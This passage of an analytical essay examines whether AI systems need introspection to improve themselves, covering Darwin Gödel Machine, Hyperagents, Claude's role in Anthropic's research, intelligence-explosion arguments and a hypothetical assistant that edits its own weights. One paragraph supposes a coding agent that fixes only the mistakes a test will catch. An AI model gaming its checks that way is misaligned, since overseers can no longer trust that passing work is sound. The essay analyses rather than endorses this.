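Liu and van der Schaar argue that lasting, general self-improvement requires an agent to do its own metacognition, which means assessing its abilities, deciding what and how to learn, and judging whether its way of learning works. They call metacognition extrinsic when a loop designed by people does these jobs. Such a loop may fail when the tasks change or the agent outgrows it. For example, an agent may become better at solving problems than a fixed checking procedure is at judging the solutions.

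The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed on paper decisions and robot rewards, which supports the first part of this argument. Its fixed instructions for diagnosing failures were written for programming, and it succeeded on the other tasks only after people rewrote those instructions. Hyperagents revised the corresponding procedure themselves. In programming, though, the original system did at least as well as the hyperagents, so an agent can make considerable progress without much metacognition of its own.

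No one yet knows whether intrinsic metacognition makes improvement last. Hyperagents have more of it than their predecessor, but they also stopped improving, possibly because their tasks and tests stayed the same. They did not choose what to learn either. Liu and van der Schaar's own examples offer some support for the idea, since Voyager directs more of its learning than earlier systems and acquires more varied skills. But those systems differ in many other ways, and the two researchers say the claim needs systematic tests.

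An agent can also satisfy their definition without introspecting. Metacognition is intrinsic if the agent itself makes the decisions during learning, and it may base them on records that anyone could read.

### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies use language models to write code, run experiments and develop new models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work.

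Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of merged code is also a poor measure of speed, because code varies in importance and people may spend more time checking it. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

These findings are compatible. If programming takes 30% of a research project's time and a model reduces that to nothing, the project takes 70% as long, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. To double the pace, the model would have to halve the project's total time, which also includes choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

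Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each new model speeds up work on the next. If one model makes research 40% faster, the next adds 20%, the next 10%, and so on, the pace levels off at just over twice the original. If every model adds another 40%, the pace is more than ten times the original after seven models. One year's figures for code or supervised research cannot show which pattern a company is following.

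Whether an AI system modifies itself also depends on what counts as the system. When Claude writes code for training a successor, the Claude that wrote it does not change. Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, computers and models, does modify itself, but companies did that before they had language models. The difference now is that machines do more of the work. People are still involved, so the company's progress is not evidence that a model could remake itself alone.

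### Where the knowledge came from

A system needs some information to choose a useful change, but that information need not come from introspection.

| System | Information that guided the change | What interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Record of skills and completed tasks | The agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code, logs, hidden tests and their results | A separate model |
| Hyperagents | Code, test scores, notes on earlier versions | The meta agent |
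| SEAL | Test scores after trial updates | A scoring and training procedure designed by people |

An outside engineer with the same files could use all of this information. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on an outside model, o1, because its designers thought o1 reasoned better than the other models available. When Claude works on a successor, it can likewise use code and experimental results that its human colleagues can read.

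Analysis of a model's internals could provide more detailed guidance. Researchers can find patterns in activations that are missing from the model's self-reports, and a large model has edited the weights of a much smaller one. If a system analyzed its own internals, it would learn about itself much as a neurologist might by studying her own brain scan. This would be self-knowledge, but not introspection as Song and colleagues define it if a third party could learn the same things as reliably with no more computation.

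Some designers would give a model's self-reports only a minor role. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes agents with a detailed self-model that covers their goals, abilities, uncertainty and history. The estimates of ability would come from test results, and the history from protected logs. The language model could summarise these records, but separate services would write the authoritative entries. The paper presents a design but no experiment, so nobody knows whether such an agent would improve faster than one with simpler records.

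Self-modification therefore does not require introspection, and these methods work whether or not the system has experiences. A system can even change itself without accurate information, as the agents that lost the ability to edit code did, but improving itself usually requires some, if only a test score that separates better versions from worse ones. The notes that Hyperagents keep also amount to a limited functional self-awareness, since they contain information about the system that guides what it does next.

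Introspection might still make self-improvement faster or more reliable. Researchers could test this by giving a system's code, logs and scores to both the model that failed and an equally capable outsider, then comparing the changes they propose. If the model that failed proposed better changes, it would have some useful knowledge of itself that the records did not contain. Nisbett and Wilson proposed the same comparison for people, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents experiments did not include it.

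## Whether the human limits apply to machines

The argument from human limits extends to machines only if its fourth premise is true, that the limits come from something every mind shares. Writers on the future of AI have debated versions of this premise for decades, though most asked how fast a machine could improve, not how well it could know itself. These questions are different, because a machine might understand itself well and still improve slowly, or improve quickly by trial and error without understanding why its changes work.

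### Copying, editing and restoring

A computer can pause a program, copy it, change one part of it, and restore the old version if the change fails. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) suggests that a digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one differently, test them at length and keep the best. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also lists ease of editing and copying among the advantages of software over brains.

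People cannot do this. A woman who wonders whether worrying less would help her think more clearly cannot live the same month twice to compare. Sotala also considers uploads, hypothetical human minds running as software. When an upload grew tired, its operators could replace it with a copy saved while it was rested. The upload would still have a human psychology, but fatigue would no longer limit its work. Some human limits may therefore depend on having a single brain that nobody can reset.

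Copying also preserves what a mind has learned. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before she can do skilled work, and nobody can copy her knowledge into the next person. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about science in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that lasting improvement requires an "extendible" method, one that produces more intelligent systems as people get better at using it. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents don't have cleverer children by becoming better at reproducing. In a talk reported in The New Atlantis, Chalmers said that brain emulation isn't extendible either, and that simulated evolution is the most plausible route. The first system would not need to be very intelligent, as long as it could create one more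 intelligent than itself.

One reply is that reading a system is different from understanding it. Anyone can read the weights of an openly published language model, but learning that one weight is 0.0137 tells them almost nothing about what that weight does. Sotala accepts that a mind would have to understand its own architecture to know which changes were sensible, and suggests that designers could make the architecture easy to understand and let the mind read its own design documents. Neural networks do not come with such documents, because engineers write the training procedure but training sets the weights. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) compares human DNA to source code that people carry without understanding how it makes them intelligent. The comparison fits a model's weights better than it fits the ordinary code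 around the model, which people wrote to be readable and which coding agents have already improved.

Another reply is that engineers have this access, but the system itself generally does not. If developers gave a model the file containing its 70 billion weights, and each weight took up only one token, the model would need 70,000 readings to get through the file at a million tokens per reading. It would have to analyse the file with software, as engineers do.

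Both replies show that being easy to edit does not give a machine self-knowledge, but they leave open whether machines share the human limit. A person cannot inspect her neurons at all, whereas a machine could have full access to its weights and would then need better methods of interpreting them.

### Crossed opacities

People know more about their goals and strategies than about their neural machinery, whereas engineers can inspect a neural network's machinery even if the network has no representation of it. Koch calls this pattern "crossed opacities" and presents it as a conditional hypothesis.

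A fair comparison between humans and machines must, above all, distinguish what a system represents about itself, what it can change about itself, and what outsiders can inspect or change. Comparing a person's knowledge of herself with an engineer's knowledge of a machine would show only that machines are easier for outsiders to inspect.

| Target | What the system represents | What the system can change | What outsiders can inspect or change |
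|---|---|---|---|
| A person's goals and strategies | A fair amount, partly reconstructed | Some of it, indirectly | Little |
| A person's neural machinery | Little | Little, or only indirectly | Some, with technical equipment |
| A current AI system's machinery | Often not established | Depends on the design and system boundary | Often a great deal |
| A reflective program's machinery | Potentially a great deal | Potentially a great deal | A great deal |
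| An AI system's evaluation criterion | Generally not established | Usually little, because people set it | A great deal |

Only the reflective program is the true opposite of a person. It would have a good model of its own machinery and use that model to change the machinery, as programs in Brian Smith's 3-LISP can do on a small scale. Koch does not claim that current AI systems fit this description.

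Experiments suggest that language models resemble people more than reflective programs in their self-knowledge. Models trained to make choices produced partly accurate reports of how they weighed ceiling height and other attributes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was false. This roughly matches the human pattern of knowing more about one's choices than about the processes that produce them. The cause may be different in models, since they learn to describe themselves from human writing. However, 3-LISP shows that a system can represent itself without this pattern.

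### Intelligence and its surroundings

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published an essay arguing that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. In such an explosion, a machine would design a more intelligent machine, which would design a still more intelligent one, and so on. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools as well as a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal language. He argued that improving the brain alone would achieve little because these other factors would still limit intelligence.

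Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world has patterns, so a method that learns patterns can succeed in many different situations. One example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives:

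P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of ½ before the first flip and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73 does better at first if the coin has that bias, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up after a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more flexible still, because she can notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule cannot do. None of these abilities would help in a world without patterns, but the theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person in our world.

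The children raised without human company are also weak evidence about machines. Nearly all children grow up among other people, so there was little selection for brains that could develop without them. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned in three days to play Go far better than any human, without studying human games. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself, but it can't test a new drug that way. Yudkowsky sees no sharp division between learning Go and learning to reason in general, but AlphaGo Zero's success does not show that the same method would work for general reasoning.

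Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all much alike, so comparing them is little help in predicting what a different kind of mind could do, just as nobody could have predicted moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, since an AI system can be outstanding at some tasks and fail at others that seem easy. Self-modification requires the ability to design and test changes, and a machine might have this ability without surpassing people at everything else.

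Chollet's argument is about how ability grows, not about self-knowledge. A machine could know everything about its own software and still make little progress because it lacked laboratory equipment or had nobody to learn from.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human-level intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve at an accelerating rate for long. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept up the pace of progress only by spending far more.

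Another reason is that one slow part can hold up the whole process. Amdahl's law, which Sotala discusses for computers with many processors, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a task becomes faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that becomes faster, and n is how many times faster it becomes. If 90% of a research project is thinking and a machine thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, the whole project goes only about 9.9 times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Yudkowsky accepts that such delays would occur, and suggests that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, even that would require thinking to make up about 98% of the work. However, a faster system could choose projects that involve less waiting, or attempt larger problems in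 the same time.

Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains on tasks such as chess. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

Diminishing returns also do not necessarily slow progress, because better AI can do research faster. Suppose each new version works 10% faster than the one before. If each improvement also takes 5% more work than the last, the time per improvement is multiplied by 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95, each round. After 20 rounds, an improvement takes about 39% as long as it did at the start. If each improvement takes 20% more work, the factor is about 1.09, and after 20 rounds an improvement takes almost six times as long.

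The history of drug research doesn't show which case applies to AI, because a new drug rarely makes the next chemist work faster. Computer chips give optimists more reason for concern, since chip designers had better computers each year and their productivity still fell. Sotala gives a more encouraging example. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times as fast at solving a standard production-planning problem. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But this was a single problem, and the improvement may not have continued.

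Thorstad's argument is only about the pace of improvement, and he doesn't claim that rapid growth is physically impossible. If he is right, an AI could still modify itself, but it might take decades to achieve what others expect within months.

### Proposed limits on recursive improvement

Yampolskiy distinguishes ordinary self-improvement from recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Some of his arguments, like Thorstad's, concern diminishing returns. Suppose a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code. The first run might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and soon it might find nothing more to improve.

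He also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little information if it receives nothing from outside. Anyone can reconstruct the program's nth version from the first version and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the millionth version contains only about 20 bits more information than the first, plus a small fixed amount. Information here means the length of the shortest description, so a program can become more capable while gaining almost no information. For example, a short program can calculate a huge table of prime numbers, and a later version that has the table can answer questions much faster. The result also does not apply to a system that learns from the world.

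Yampolskiy sketches a more direct proof of impossibility. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. But this argument uses "can" both for what a program is able to do now and for what it is able to learn to do. A student who can learn to read Greek in two years still cannot read it today.

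Yampolskiy's arguments about self-knowledge are more relevant to the fourth premise. He suggests that understanding a system may take disproportionately more intelligence as the system becomes more complex. A system that understood itself at first could therefore lose that ability as it improved. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He gives the example of a squirrel, which cannot understand a squirrel's brain.

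The squirrel example has the same weakness as Emerson Pugh's saying about the brain, because one mind's failure to understand itself does not show that every mind must fail. Engineers keep large programs understandable by dividing them into parts with simple connections, and a self-modifying system could do the same, perhaps at some loss of performance. Yampolskiy also argues that a complete self-model would use up all of a system's memory and require an endless series of further models. Programs that print their own code show that a full self-description does not need so much memory, although a system that tries to simulate itself exactly does run into limits.

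Yampolskiy also points out that it is difficult to test a successor more intelligent than oneself. Testing is easier when a solution is simpler to check than to find. For example, someone who cannot find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can easily check that 83 × 97 is correct. There is no such simple check for a plan to reform a country's schools, and a system might not recognise that a successor's plan was better. Yampolskiy still thinks the ultimate limits on intelligence are probably far above present systems.

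### Improvement without understanding

Weak self-knowledge need not be a serious obstacle to a system's improvement, because improvement doesn't always require understanding. No understanding guided the evolution of the human brain, and gradient descent improves neural networks that nobody fully understands. Koch classes gradient descent as a blind form of modification because it doesn't require the network to represent what is changing.

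But blind search can be very slow. Herbert Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tried them blindly would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicked when it reached the right setting, she would need only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. She could use the clicks to learn which dials were set correctly without understanding how the lock works.

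Evolution gets little feedback of this sort, because an animal's survival doesn't show which of its genes helped. Gradient descent gets much more, because it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error. Testing the weights one at a time would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. The standard method, backpropagation, uses the exact structure of the network to calculate all the effects with about as much computation as a few runs. Gradient descent therefore doesn't require an understanding of the network, but it does require detailed information about it, and people have no comparable information about their own neurons.

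Blind search can also miss good designs. Yudkowsky notes that evolution never produced animals with wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. An engineer who understands the problem can go straight to the new design. Understanding also helps a system avoid changes that would pass a test but do damage elsewhere. It is therefore most valuable when each trial takes weeks or a mistake would be irreversible, and least valuable when a machine can safely run a million trials overnight.

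### Reliability and capability

Researchers who want to improve AI metacognition often hope to make systems more reliable as well as more capable. Belinda Li argues in *Introspective Interpretability* that a model with accurate information about its own processing could detect when it was relying on a misleading cue and correct itself before answering.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A monitor flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and, by mistake, 10 of the 80 right ones. If the model declines to answer the 25 flagged questions, it gets 70 of the other 75 right, or 93%. This makes it more reliable, but it gives 10 fewer correct answers. If it instead works harder on the flagged questions and gets 20 of them right, it answers 90 of the 100 correctly. The same monitor can therefore improve reliability or capability, depending on how the system uses the warnings.

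Greater capability doesn't always bring better metacognition. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer. Models trained to reason step by step often did worse than models without that training. Some expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a confident answer, so the problem was partly control. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

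Reliability can also mean doing what people want, and whether better metacognition improves this kind of reliability depends on how the system evaluates its own work. A programming agent that can predict which of its mistakes a test will catch might fix all its mistakes or only those. If its only criterion is passing the test, better metacognition helps it pass while leaving the other mistakes in place. The case that metacognition improves reliability is therefore strongest for mistakes that the system's own criterion counts as mistakes.

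### An AI that studies its own copy

Consider a medical assistant that tends to agree with whatever illness a user suggests. Its developers let it copy its own weights and use interpretability tools, which are programs for analysing what happens inside a neural network. It could then work as follows:

1. It runs the copy on 1,000 patient records, each with and without a suggestion from the user.
2. It looks for a pattern in the copy's activations that appears when the suggestion changes the diagnosis.
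3. It weakens that pattern and checks whether the copy still follows the suggestions.
4. It tests the changed copy on other medical questions to see whether the change has done any damage.
5. If the results are good, it makes the same change to itself and keeps the old version.

The assistant gains self-knowledge mostly by doing ordinary science on a copy of itself, rather than by introspection. It observes the copy's states and infers that it works the same way itself. Another model with the same copy, tools and computing power could learn the same things.

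Part of the process could still involve privileged access, although the comparisons between runs would be ordinary experiments. The assistant might have an advantage in interpreting the copy's activations because it represents information the same way. Li reports early experiments in which models explained some of their own computations better than other models did, especially when they had few examples to learn from. If the assistant also did better than an equally capable outsider with the same tools, that advantage would be evidence of introspection under Li's definition.

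The method removes one of the most important limits on human self-knowledge. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study could not go back and choose again with the stockings in a different order, so neither they nor the researchers could tell whether position had determined any particular choice. The assistant can run its copy twice from the same state, with the same random numbers, and change only the user's suggestion. If the diagnosis changes, the suggestion caused the change in that case.

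| Human limit | Effect of studying a copy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People often cannot tell what caused a choice | The assistant can test each suspected cause | It has to think of the right cause to test |
| Attending to a skill can disrupt it | The assistant's own work continues undisturbed | The copy takes memory and computation |
| People cannot inspect their neural machinery | The assistant can record every activation | The tools may miss or misread important patterns |
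| New habits take weeks to form | The assistant can edit its weights directly | Finding and testing a good edit may take a long time |
| People cannot return to an earlier state of mind | The assistant can restore its old version | Somebody has to notice that the change was harmful |

The assistant's findings about itself can go out of date when it changes itself, just as a classifier trained on a model's old activations can when the model changes. Li describes a similar problem in training models to explain themselves, because the training can alter the behaviour that the explanations describe.

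A copy does not help the assistant avoid its faults in reasoning, either. If it tends to agree with suggestions, it may accept the first explanation its tools suggest. A person who investigates her own bias has the same problem, and both would benefit from an outside reviewer who does not share the fault.
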